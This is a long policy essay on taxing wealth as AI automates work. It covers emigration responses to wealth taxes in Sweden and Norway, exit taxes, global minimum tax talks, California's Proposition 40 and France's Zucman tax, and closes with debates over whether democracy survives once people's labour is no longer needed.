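When a business owner left Sweden, employment in her firms fell by 33 percent, mostly because some of those firms closed. But other Swedish firms absorbed 45 percent of the closed ones, and the employees lost little in the long run. The emigration caused by a one-percentage-point tax increase lowered output across the whole economy by 0.10 percent. Emigration did far less damage than the owners' deaths in the American study by Smith and colleagues, because many emigrants kept control of their firms from abroad.

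Sweden exempted most large stakes in private firms from the tax, so its business owners had less reason to leave than the headline rate suggests. But Denmark taxed such stakes in full, and Jakobsen and colleagues found similar responses there.

They also estimate that for each dollar from a wealth tax, the government loses 22 cents because people move and 54 cents because those who stay save less, avoid tax or evade it. If the two losses add up, the government keeps only about a quarter of the dollar. So the study eases concerns about emigration, but not about wealth taxes in general.

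Swiss evidence also suggests that moving is the smaller problem. Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, found that when a canton cut its wealth tax by one percentage point, the wealth its residents declared rose by at least 43 percent within six years. Moves accounted for only 24 percent of the increase, even though moving between cantons is much easier than moving abroad.

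#### Norway after 2022

Norway looks more alarming. In 2022 a new government raised the wealth tax from 0.85 to 1.1 percent on fortunes above 20 million kroner (about $2 million) and also raised the tax on dividends. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol, 2025) compared households worth more than 100 million kroner with households worth 15 to 25 million, whose average tax rate hardly changed. The share of the richer group that emigrated rose from 0.2 percent a year to more than 2 percent. Those who left were on average twice as rich as those who stayed. About 40 percent of them owned and ran firms, and the revenue of those firms then fell by 12.6 percent relative to other firms.

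Blandhol put these responses into a model of the economy and found that the reform would eventually reduce wealth tax revenue by more than 80 percent, mostly because of emigration. It would reduce output by 1.3 percent.

Norway's wealth tax revenue has gone up so far. Heidelberger (2026), in *Norway's Wealth Taxes Drive a Few Rich People Away*, cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that estimates at most 100 people left because of the reforms. Wealth tax revenue rose by 71.5 percent between 2021 and 2024, and would have risen by 75 percent if nobody had left.

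The two estimates differ mainly in what they imply about later departures. If 2 percent of the richest people left every year for 30 years, 45 percent of them would be gone. But the working paper found that most of the departures took place in 2022 and 2023, and Blandhol's data end in 2022, during the rush. For now, it seems more likely that this was a brief rush of people who were ready to leave anyway, though three years of revenue can't rule out a slow, continuing outflow. BNN Bloomberg reports that 105 of the 400 richest Norwegians live abroad or have transferred wealth to relatives who do.

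These studies are weak evidence about the effects of a very heavy tax. They cover changes of about a percentage point, and emigration might rise much faster at 5 or 10 percent. AI would also remove one reason to stay, because an owner whose AI runs her firm wouldn't have to manage it from a distance if she moved abroad. Her departure wouldn't harm the firm either, so the country would lose only her taxes and her spending.

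Rich people have other reasons to stay, such as family. Borger Borgenhaug, a property tycoon who left Norway in 2022, told Reuters in Lucerne that he missed his grandchildren.

### Taxing people who leave

Switzerland attracts rich Norwegians even though it also taxes wealth. Ma (2026), in *One of the world's richest countries has taxed personal wealth*, gives an effective rate of 0.7 percent on a fortune of $1 billion in Zurich. But unlike Norway, Switzerland doesn't tax these Norwegians' capital gains. *Behavioral Responses to Special Tax Regimes for the Super–Rich* (2026) describes how Swiss cantons have also competed for rich foreigners for more than a century by offering to tax their spending instead of their income.

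Norway has responded with an exit tax. An emigrant owes 37.84 percent of the gains on her shares above 3 million kroner, as if she had sold them the day before leaving. If her shares cost nothing and are worth 103 million kroner, she owes 37.84 million. She would owe much the same tax if she stayed and sold them, so the exit tax mainly removes a tax advantage of leaving. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Response to the request for information on the Norwegian exit tax rules* (2025) explains that owners can let profits build up inside a company without paying personal tax on them, and that Norway loses the right to tax the gain once they live elsewhere. Paying capital gains tax therefore "becomes voluntary" without an exit tax, according to an expert in NHH's *We need an exit tax! How to design it?*

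Whether Norway's exit tax works depends on its details. According to BDO, people who left before 29 November 2022 could escape the tax after five years abroad, which may help explain the rush to leave. People who leave now can pay at once, in instalments over 12 years, or in full with interest after 12 years. Schjødt, a Norwegian law firm, adds that 70 percent of any dividends they receive in the meantime go towards the bill, and that the bill isn't reduced if the shares later collapse in value.

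Norway can't require people to pay the tax as they leave. The European Court of Justice has ruled repeatedly that a country may calculate the tax on the day someone leaves but must let them defer payment, because European law protects free movement.

Deferral costs the government little while fortunes grow slowly. But fast growth would shrink the bill relative to the fortune, just as it would shrink West Germany's instalments. If the fortune grew 24 percent a year, the bill, ignoring interest, would be only about 3 percent of it after 12 years. An exit tax also covers only the gains made before departure, and in an economy with capital-driven growth, nearly all the wealth would come afterwards.

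A government could avoid this by taking its payment in shares. It could also keep taxing people after they leave. The United States taxes its citizens on their worldwide income wherever they live, so an American who moves to Monaco still files an American tax return, and her bank there has to report her account. She can escape by giving up her citizenship, but if she is worth more than $2 million, she usually pays an exit tax on her unrealised gains. Few other countries could easily copy this system, because few could pressure banks around the world into reporting accounts.

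### Where international talks stand

Companies move a great deal of profit on paper, which doesn't require building a new factory or moving home. Kimberly Clausing writes in *The future of US international corporate tax reform* (2026) that American multinationals book vastly disproportionate earnings in the places with the lowest tax rates.

In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed on Pillar Two, a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of multinationals with revenue above €750 million. If a company pays only 5 percent in a haven, the country where its parent company is based can collect the other 10. If that country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. A haven therefore gains nothing by charging less than 15 percent and may as well collect the money itself. The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that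 Ireland expects €5 billion from its own top-up tax in 2027.

The United States withdrew its support in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office. His administration threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the top-ups, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* (2026). A year later the members of the agreement accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement. It exempts groups with an American parent from both of the rules that let one country collect tax that another has not, on the grounds that American law already taxes their profits sufficiently (Mayer Brown, 2026). American companies still have to pay the top-up taxes that countries such as Ireland charge on profits earned there.

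Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, think this is better than abandoning the minimum tax. It is also a mild version of what Trammell and Patel fear, because a country too important to sanction got its companies excused, including most of the leading AI developers.

A minimum tax on people has made less progress. In 2024 Brazil, which then chaired the G20 group of large economies, promoted a proposal by the economist Gabriel Zucman that billionaires everywhere should pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. Zucman estimated that the tax would raise $200 billion to $250 billion a year from about 3,000 people. The G20's leaders promised only to cooperate on taxing the very rich effectively. The American government opposed a joint tax, and no agreement has followed.

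The United Nations is negotiating a tax convention that would give poorer countries more say. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes a framework treaty with two protocols, one on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones, and one on settling disputes. Negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December 2026 and plan to send final texts to the General Assembly in September 2027. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025.

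The Nairobi draft is still weak on tax competition. On 4 December the campaign group Tax Justice Network reported that the article on harmful tax practices wouldn't require countries to end existing ones or stop them from creating new ones. African countries wanted members to "adopt" measures against these practices rather than "explore" them, but Switzerland, Belgium and several others objected.

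### What one large country could tax alone

Even without other countries' agreement, the United States can tax land, natural resources and whatever Americans buy. It can also tax the worldwide wealth or income of its citizens, who include most people with large AI fortunes. A wealth tax would face a constitutional challenge, however.

The United States could also tax American companies on profits they book abroad. Clausing proposes raising the corporate tax rate to nearly 30 percent for the largest companies and charging about 23 to 25 percent on almost all their foreign income, so shifting profit to a tax haven would save them little. The whole package would raise about 0.9 percent of GDP. A much higher rate would give companies a stronger reason to move their headquarters, and new firms a reason to start elsewhere.

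New investment by foreigners is the hardest thing for a large country to tax heavily on its own. The country can't tax these investors as residents or citizens, and they will build elsewhere once the tax exceeds the advantage of building in that country. The European Union could probably do much of what the United States can if its members acted together, but EU tax decisions generally need unanimity, and any member can gain by holding out.

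Most of the world's voters don't live in a country with many AI owners to tax. A majority in Kenya can tax data centres in Kenya and what Kenyans spend on AI, but it cannot tax a shareholder in California. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to slow or end poor countries' catch-up with rich ones, because that catch-up has depended on equipping underused workers with imported machines. The countries that most needed a share of the owners' income would then depend on other countries' voters to provide it.

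## What are voters, governments and AI companies doing about it now?

Unlike most of the world's voters, Californians live near the owners of AI companies. A few hundred billionaires live in the state, and many of them made their money as executives or investors in technology companies, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), the official analysis of a proposal to tax them. On 3 November 2026, 52 percent of voters rejected the proposal.

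The French parliament has debated a similar tax since early 2025 and has mostly rejected it. AI leaders have proposed higher taxes on their own industry, while some of the richest people in technology paid to defeat one.

### California's billionaire tax

Proposition 40 was a capital levy. Anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026 and was worth more than $1.1 billion would have owed 5 percent of their whole net worth. People worth between $1 billion and $1.1 billion would have owed a lower rate. Pensions, retirement accounts and directly held real estate were mostly exempt. Someone with $20 billion in shares would have paid $1 billion in 2027, or a little more if they paid in instalments over five years.

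The union behind the measure, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, wanted the money to make up for federal health care cuts, and 90 percent of it would have gone to health care. So the campaign wasn't about AI, although AI had increased many of the fortunes.

The fortunes had certainly swollen. Supporters' figures, which appear in the Hoover Institution's *PROP 40*, a critical analysis from a research centre at Stanford, show the wealth of California's billionaires rising from $843 billion in 2022 to more than $2 trillion at the end of 2025. At that pace they would have made back the 5 percent in about two months. (Some of the rise came from new people joining the list.)

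Przeworski and Wallerstein found that owners respond most to a tax they can see coming. The drafters tried to prevent this by choosing a residency date that would be long past by the election, but they filed the measure 77 days before that date. At least six billionaires publicly left in time, including Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The Hoover Institution calculates that these departures removed $536 billion, or nearly 30 percent of the wealth the state had hoped to tax. Supporters replied that nobody can really change their legal residence in 77 days, which the courts would have had to decide.

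The two sides also disagreed about whether the tax would leave the state with more money. Supporters expected it to raise $100 billion. The Hoover Institution expected it to raise $40 billion at most, and to cause a net loss of at least $25 billion after counting the future income tax lost from departing billionaires. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected it to raise tens of billions of dollars and to reduce income tax revenue by probably less than $1 billion a year.

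The official figures make a net loss look unlikely. If the state's discount rate is 3 percentage points above the growth rate of future revenue, losing $1 billion a year forever costs it about $33 billion in today's money, which is less than the $40 billion. Hoover's conclusion holds only if the exodus is bigger or the discount rate is lower.

Opponents had a better argument against the claim that the tax would be "one-time". The legislature could have amended the measure, including its promise not to repeat the tax, by a two-thirds vote. Opponents also pointed to a "temporary" surcharge on high incomes, which California introduced in 2012 and extended in 2016. Voters extended that surcharge indefinitely on the same day that they rejected Proposition 40.

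### What the campaign cost

The union spent $31 million just on gathering signatures (Mehta, 2026, *Controversial Billionaire Tax Will Appear on November Ballot in California*). A committee that opposed the tax raised more than $333 million, and opponents outspent supporters by about 10 to 1 (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*). The fight accounted for nearly half of all the money spent on California's ballot measures that year (Poston, 2026, *Who are the billionaires behind the $304 million effort*).

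Brin alone gave just over $100 million. His fortune was about $270 billion (Wright and Duffy, 2026, *A Google co-founder is spending $100 million to defeat California’s wealth tax*), so he would have owed up to $13.5 billion if the courts had decided that he still lived in California. At that amount, the donation was financially worthwhile if it reduced his chance of paying by one percentage point. It was about the same share of his wealth as $370 is for someone with $1 million.

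The $333 million was less than 1 percent of even Hoover's estimate of the revenue, so the opponents of Proposition 40 could rationally have spent far more.

It isn't clear that the money decided the result. The vote was close enough for a small effect to matter, but prominent Democrats also opposed the tax, including Governor Gavin Newsom. The voter guide on the California Secretary of State's *Prop 40* page also lists the state's School Boards Association and Primary Care Association as opponents, even though the revenue was meant for health care and, to a lesser extent, education. In June the union offered to cut the rate to 2 percent, but Newsom's office still considered the plan flawed.

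Besides rejecting the billionaire tax, Californians narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from introducing new taxes on people's financial assets. The same committee backed it. Legislators can't override the ban, but voters can repeal it at a later election, so it isn't entrenched. The union plans to try again in 2028, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Voters may be no more supportive then. The political scientist Wesley Hussey told the Associated Press that he didn't expect such a good Democratic electorate again soon.

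Some AI owners didn't mind the tax. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and would have owed several billion dollars, said in January 2026 that he was "perfectly fine" with it.

### Voters taxed high incomes instead

Voters in the same election were quite willing to tax the rich in other ways. They want to do it "but only sometimes", as Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026), in *Tax the rich — sometimes*, put it. ABC News lists these tax increases and extensions from 2026:

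| State | Tax | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| California | Surcharge on individual incomes above $371,000, extended indefinitely | Voters |
| Washington | 9.9% on household income above $1 million | Voters, who upheld it |
| Colorado | Graduated income tax, with 8.4% above $1 million | Voters |
| Hawaii, Maine, Rhode Island | New taxes on people with incomes above $1 million | Legislatures |

These laws tax the rich but often miss the largest capital owners. A surgeon who earns $1.2 million pays the tax, but an owner whose shares rise by $1 billion pays nothing on the gain until she sells. She can borrow against the shares in the meantime.

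Gabriel Zucman, who proposed the global minimum tax on billionaires, has tried to measure how much tax such people escape. A review of his book *We Need to Tax Billionaires*, published by the University of Technology Sydney, gives his figures for France. Counting all taxes, working-class people pay about 45 percent of their income, the middle classes about 50 percent and the upper classes slightly more. The ultra-rich pay 13 percent, including 2 percent in income tax. They mostly do this by leaving profits in personal holding companies, so that very little reaches them as taxable income.

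The rate depends on what counts as an owner's income and on whether her companies' taxes count as hers. In 2023 the Institut des politiques publiques, a French research institute, included corporate tax and put the rate for the 75 richest households at 26 percent, twice Zucman's figure. But it also found that the rate peaked lower down, at 46 percent among the richest 0.1 percent. So tax rates in France seem to fall at the very top, and raising the top rate of income tax would do little to change that.

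### France keeps voting on the Zucman tax

In France, Zucman's minimum tax would require people with fortunes above €100 million to pay at least 2 percent of their wealth each year in income and wealth taxes combined. Someone worth €1 billion who already pays €5 million a year in these taxes would owe another €15 million, while someone with the same fortune who already pays €20 million would owe nothing extra. Zucman says billionaires' fortunes grow by about 6 percent a year on average, so the tax would take at most a third of the growth.

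In February 2025 the National Assembly passed the tax by 116 votes to 39, with most of its 577 members absent. The Senate rejected it in June by 188 to 129. Orbitax's *French Senate Rejects Wealth Tax on Ultra-Rich* (2025) reports that the tax would have affected about 4,000 people and raised an estimated €15 billion to €25 billion.

The left brought the wealth tax back during the autumn budget debate and threatened to bring down the government over it. This time more members turned up, and the Assembly rejected the tax by 228 votes to 172, according to AFP's *French lawmakers reject wealth tax as budget tensions mount* (2025). The National Rally, a nationalist party with many working-class supporters, voted against it. Those supporters had mostly chosen the party for other reasons, such as its position on immigration. Scheve and Stasavage found the same problem in earlier elections, where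 voters had to choose between whole parties rather than individual policies.

The government objected that France had never taxed business assets, according to Bloomberg Tax's *French Lawmakers Reject Wealth Tax Proposals for Budget* (2025). The Socialists therefore offered a milder wealth tax that exempted innovative and family-owned companies, but lawmakers rejected it too.

On the same day, the Assembly voted by 163 to 150 for a tax on "unproductive wealth", which would cover assets such as art, jewellery and some life insurance policies. The vote wasn't final, according to The Connexion's *MPs vote to replace France’s property wealth tax with ‘unproductive wealth’ levy*. Still, the Assembly was willing to tax billionaires' art but not their companies. This is what one would expect if legislators spare the rich because the economy needs their investment, but also if business owners lobby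 harder than art collectors.

Little changed in France in 2026. The Assembly rejected several versions of the Zucman tax in October (Boursorama, *Budget : l'Assemblée rejette la taxe Zucman sur les "ultrariches"*, 2026), and the Senate's right and centre did the same in November (Jacquot, *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman*, 2026). Both chambers also refused to restore the wealth tax that France abolished in 2018. But this parliament struggles to agree on any measure. Between those two votes, the Assembly unanimously rejected the 2027 budget text (Euronews, *Budget 2027 : l'Assemblée nationale rejette le texte à l'unanimité*, 2026).

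### Congress

Several Democrats in Washington have proposed taxes on fortunes or automation. In October 2025 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, published a report on AI and jobs that called for a "robot tax" on large companies. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna proposed a tax of 5 percent a year on the wealth of billionaires. It would be much heavier than California's levy, and billionaires couldn't avoid it by moving to another state. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for new taxes on wealth and on data centres, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*.

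Congress has passed none of these. Its biggest recent tax law, which Republicans passed in July 2025, instead made most of Donald Trump's earlier income tax cuts permanent and raised the amount a person can leave to heirs free of federal estate tax to $15 million. Democrats did well in the 2026 elections, but Trump can veto tax bills until January 2029.

### What AI leaders say they want

Some AI leaders now propose policies that sound similar to Warren's. In April 2026 OpenAI published a programme that included a public wealth fund, taxes on AI-driven returns and on automated labour, and a four-day working week. Of the two taxes, only the one on automated labour would discourage firms from automating. Altman has moved from favouring universal basic income to favouring "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed cash payment.

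In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, made "a pragmatic argument" to other billionaires that they should support a well-designed tax on AI wealth, because otherwise they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

Amodei's argument is sensible as long as the majority can vote. But it relies on owners' fear of the majority, so it would no longer persuade them if AI ever gave them no reason to be afraid. Owners who expect to become safer over time also have a reason to stall. The argument would therefore help the majority most if it led to a law soon.

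Elon Musk wants the federal government to send everyone cheques large enough to provide a "universal HIGH INCOME". He argues that this won't cause inflation, because AI and robots will increase the supply of goods faster than the supply of money. Carl Rhodes of the University of Technology Sydney complains that the technology billionaires mostly don't say what political mechanism would distribute this abundance.

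Musk's claim about inflation is partly right. When an economy grows, people want to hold more money, and a government can print the extra money without raising prices. Suppose the public and the banks want to hold government-issued money worth a fifth of annual national income, roughly the American level. If the economy grows 3 percent a year, the government can print about 0.6 percent of national income annually, and at 24 percent growth it can print nearly 5 percent. That would pay for a modest cheque at first, and for a large one only after the economy had grown many times over. To give people a bigger share, the government would have to tax the owners, borrow from them or own some of the machines itself.

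Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, suggests that the bottom half of earners should pay no federal income tax. This would cost the government little, since they pay only about 3 percent of that tax now, but it would not help people who had lost their wages.

### What they spend money on

According to company filings, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million. Leading the Future, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, collected $125 million that year. Its biggest donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It backs candidates who want light national rules for AI instead of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

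Both groups campaign about regulation, so these donations don't contradict what OpenAI and Amodei have said about tax, but they show what the donors consider urgent. An AI company gives up very little by endorsing a tax that no legislature is about to pass, and may even benefit if the endorsement makes harsher proposals look unnecessary. Lobbying for a bill that specified a rate would be much better evidence that a company meant its endorsement.

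OpenAI's foundation has set aside $250 million to help workers and communities cope with disruption and to test ways of sharing AI's gains, according to Axios. That is a large sum for a charity, but one committee raised more than that to defeat a tax in a single state.

### Polls are friendlier than laws

Taxes on the rich get much more support in polls than in parliaments. In September 2025 the pollster Ifop asked about 1,000 French adults whether they supported a 2 percent tax on fortunes above €100 million, and 86 percent said yes. The National Assembly rejected the tax the next month. The Socialist Party, which favours the tax, had commissioned the poll, but even if true support were 20 points lower, about two-thirds of adults would still have backed it.

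Support is lower in the United States. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,086 adults whether tax rates on household income above $400,000 should rise, fall or stay the same, and 58 percent wanted them to rise.

Answering these poll questions has no consequences for respondents, and the questions don't mention any drawbacks. Californians had heard for months that Proposition 40 would drive billionaires away and damage the state's budget. Some may have believed this even though they liked the idea of taxing billionaires. Polls taken before a campaign are weak evidence of how much support would remain after one.

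Worrying about AI is also different from wanting to tax it. In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. People who worry about AI might want politicians to ban it, regulate it, keep it out of their children's schools, or tax its owners.

### Owners are still needed

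California voters' rejection of a tax on capital owners doesn't refute the argument that AI will make those owners dispensable, because the argument predicts that voters will hesitate to tax them heavily while the economy still needs them. Approval wouldn't have confirmed the argument either, since a few more people might have voted yes to protect their health insurance, whatever they thought about AI.

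In California, people who argued for a no vote warned more about lost tax revenue than about lost investment. The top 1 percent of earners pay 40 to 50 percent of the state's income tax, according to the Hoover Institution, so the state loses revenue if they leave.

AI would make this dependence worse. If owners came to pay 80 percent of all income tax, a state that lost a quarter of its owners and their income would lose a fifth of its income tax revenue, even if every machine kept running. Owners who were no longer needed as producers could still have a lot of leverage as taxpayers, as long as they could leave and take their taxable income with them.

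A national tax on citizens, or a tax on the machines where they are located, would reduce that leverage. So the next few votes will be more informative if they involve taxes that owners can't easily escape. It would also help to know whether people who have lost their wages to AI are more likely to vote for wealth taxes than their neighbours who haven't. If they aren't, the fourth step of the argument, that a majority will want heavy taxation, will look doubtful well before full automation arrives.

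## Would democracy last once most people's work is not needed?

A majority can tax capital owners heavily only if elections still decide the law and the state still enforces it. States first appeared about five thousand years ago, and almost all of them were dictatorships until about two hundred years ago. *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel 2021) argues that dictatorship is more likely than not to become the normal form of government again.

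Part of his argument is that two centuries is a short time for a social trend. Democracy in ancient Greece also lasted a couple of centuries and then disappeared. This is weak evidence, because some trends, such as the spread of states, never reversed, and nearly all of those old dictatorships ruled farming societies. In the more useful part of the essay, he asks why democracy spread when it did and whether automation would remove the causes.

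### Why elites gave people the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites gave the poor the vote to prevent revolution, even though voters can raise taxes on the rich. A promise of money would have been less credible, because the elite would have no reason to keep paying once the threat of revolution had passed. Economists call this a commitment problem, and a government that promises never to repeat a capital levy has the same one. Extending the vote solves the elite's problem because the poor can then set taxes themselves, even after the threat has passed.

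Here is a simplified version of their model with invented numbers. A poor household earns $40,000 a year, and the highest workable tax on the rich would add $30,000 a year. A revolution would give the household $62,500 a year from then on, after accounting for the damage to the economy. The poor can revolt only in some years, and an elite that keeps its power will pay them only in those years.

| When the poor can revolt | Average income if the elite only promises money | What the elite does |
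|---|---|---|
| Never | $40,000 | Pays nothing |
| 3 years in 10 | $49,000 | Extends the vote |
| 9 years in 10 | $67,000 | Pays in those years and keeps power |

With the vote, the household gets $70,000 every year and has no reason to revolt. Without it, the household will revolt whenever it can unless promises are worth at least $62,500, which requires a threat in at least three years out of four. (This ignores interest.)

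The model therefore predicts that a very well-organised working class may get money instead of democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe and built a welfare state while landowners and industrialists kept control. Britain and France had weaker labour movements but extended the vote. The British prime minister Earl Grey said in 1831 that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In 1867, a year after riots in Hyde Park, Parliament expanded the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

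Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. Their rulers had kept their thrones but could see that they might lose them. Foreign revolutions also spread democratic ideas, so fear may not have been the only reason. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably also contributed, especially when women got the vote. AI wouldn't necessarily remove any of these other causes.

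If AI made revolt impossible, a dictator would be in the first row of the table and pay nothing. The model is less informative about countries that are already democracies, because it assumes that an elite can't take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by saying that once people have political parties, it is hard to exclude them. They dropped the assumption in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, where the rich can stage coups. AI might make it much easier to exclude people, so the assumption may fail when democracy most depends on it.

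AI companies that promise to share their profits after full automation have a commitment problem too, because by then they might no longer need workers, customers or the goodwill of legislators.

### When can the rich live with democracy?

In *Democracy and inequality*, the political scientist Carles Boix (2001) assumes that the rich compare the taxes they would pay in a democracy with the cost of stopping other people from voting. Those taxes will be low if incomes are fairly equal, as in Meltzer and Richard's model, or if capital can easily leave, so the rich accept democracy most easily under these conditions. This helps explain why some farming societies, such as Norway, Switzerland and the north-eastern United States, were partly democratic before they industrialised.

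Full automation would probably increase inequality, which in Boix's theory makes the rich more hostile to democracy. Its effect on how easily they can move their assets is less clear. Owners of robot factories that can operate anywhere have little to fear from voters, while owners of data centres tied to a particular power grid are more like landowners, who can't move their assets. The theory also implies that an unequal democracy is safest when voters can't take very much, which is a problem for the case for heavy taxation.

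Garfinkel argues that dividing a car factory among the public does more damage than dividing an estate into farms, so industrial workers had less reason to demand redistribution. Factory owners also benefited from some of what voters wanted, such as schools. Automation would reverse both effects, since the state could redistribute shares without disrupting production and owners would gain nothing from an educated public. The changes that make heavy taxes less damaging to the economy would therefore also make owners more afraid of elections.

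### What governments get from people

Luke Drago, who developed Rudolf Laine's argument about capital and AI, calls the danger the "intelligence curse". The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with valuable oil or minerals to remain poor and badly governed. Drago argues that governments and companies invest in people both because people bring in money and because they can threaten those in power. If the money came from AI, governments would have less reason to pay for schools, hospitals or reliable courts.

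In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues think people could lose control without anyone trying to take it from them. The state depends on citizens to work, pay taxes, fight and staff its offices, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than elections to keep governments responsive. But each ministry or army would have good reasons to replace people with AI, because AI would be cheaper and rival states would be doing the same.

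Carvalho argues that the result would be worse than feudalism. A feudal lord was far richer than his peasants but depended on them for food, and he lived among stewards, clerks and blacksmiths to whom he had obligations. Owners with robots could do without all of these people, and Carvalho expects them to have no incentive to support a basic income.

These scenarios depend on AI continuing to improve while human institutions decay. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several accounts of gradual disempowerment. If decaying institutions disrupted the power grids or chip factories that AI relies on, states would need people for longer.

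#### Strikes

A strike works because the employer loses money until the workers return. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell describes how striking American dockworkers demanded a complete ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They didn't get the ban, but they won protection against fully automated equipment. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scripts in 2023 after nearly five months on strike. Both groups succeeded because employers still needed them. Strikes can slow automation, but workers lose this power once their jobs are fully automated.

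#### Taxes paid

According to Dorrell, taxes on employment made up 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024, and 46 percent in Britain. A government that needs this money has a reason to keep people healthy, skilled and reasonably cooperative. If it came to rely on AI companies for revenue instead, it would have a reason to please them. Carvalho expects the AI industry to gain power over what the government funds as part of a deal to replace the lost income tax.

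He also thinks rich families could escape some taxes by leaving the market. Today, a family that owns a car factory pays tax on its profits, its employees' wages and what it buys. If it converted the factory to make robots, and the robots grew its food and made its clothes, there would be no sales or wages to tax.

But states collect taxes by threatening force, so they don't need owners' goodwill. The government could tax the value of the family's land and robots even if the family never sold anything. Owners also need the state because, as Borretti noted, it enforces their property rights. This is a good reply as long as officials obey the law and the state has more force than the owners do.

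Successful taxation could leave people dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people live on state payments, the state gains economic power over them and they lose economic power over the state. In Venezuela's 2018 presidential election, for example, government supporters set up stands near polling stations where voters could scan the identity cards they used to receive benefits. Equal payments guaranteed by law to everyone would be harder to use as a threat, but that protection also depends on courts and officials enforcing the law.

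### Rich democracies and oil states

Rich democracies rarely collapse. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) covered 1920 to 2019 and found that high economic development continues to sustain competition between parties. Even where democracy had started to erode, it survived more often than it broke down. In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), the political scientist Daniel Treisman estimated from historical data that the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States was extremely low.

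Full automation would make countries much richer, but we can't tell from the survival of rich democracies whether that wealth would protect democracy. Rich democracies have nearly always owed most of their wealth to people's work. Oil states are the closest thing to a test, because their governments can become rich without a productive population.

The political scientist Michael Ross published the best-known evidence in 2001. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and for the many Muslim-majority countries among them. He suggested three reasons. Oil governments can keep taxes low and buy support, they can afford larger security forces, and their people don't move into the skilled jobs that help them organise. All three might also apply to a government funded by AI.

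Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in 2011. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that countries didn't become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. If anything, they became more democratic. Many oil-rich dictatorships may have been dictatorships before anyone found oil there.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect of oil changed in the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that after this change, oil did make it harder for dictatorships to become democracies. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence. It suggests that the danger comes more from a ruler's control of the revenue than from the resource itself, so a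 dictator who taxed AI heavily might become harder to remove.

Norway is more encouraging. It adopted its constitution in 1814, gave all men the vote in 1898 and all women in 1913, and discovered a major oil field only in 1969. By then it had strong parties and courts and a professional civil service, and oil didn't weaken its democracy. Several of the countries that lead in AI are also old democracies and would enter full automation in a similar position. But Norwegians still do most of the country's work, including policing it, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its people.

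Some oil states treat their citizens well even without democracy. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers were more generous because revolutionary movements had threatened to overthrow them.

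If that is right, the comparison supports the pessimists. Oman's government needed its people not to revolt, even though it didn't need their labour. A government that could use AI to prevent revolts wouldn't have that reason to be generous.

### Soldiers and officials

Governments that needed mass armies had to offer something in return. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, including many who had fought in the First World War without the right to vote. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was still conscripting men of 18 for the Vietnam War.

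The United States ended conscription in 1973, and fewer than 1 in 200 Americans now serve in the active-duty forces. The share of American workers in unions has also fallen, from about a third in the 1950s to about a tenth. Neither change ended democracy, so it can survive the loss of some of the pressures that helped create it. But Kulveit argues, in a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, that AI would weaken all of these pressures at roughly the same time.

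A small professional army still consists of people who can refuse an order. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, East German security forces stood ready to stop about 70,000 demonstrators but let them march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Officials can also resist by resigning, telling a journalist or working slowly. This is probably the most important protection that automation would remove. If a government orders 1,000 soldiers to fire on a crowd, a few hundred refusals may be enough to stop it. If it sends 1,000 robots running the same software, probably either all of them will refuse or none will. (A small group could also use such robots to seize power without having to recruit many people who might expose the plot.)

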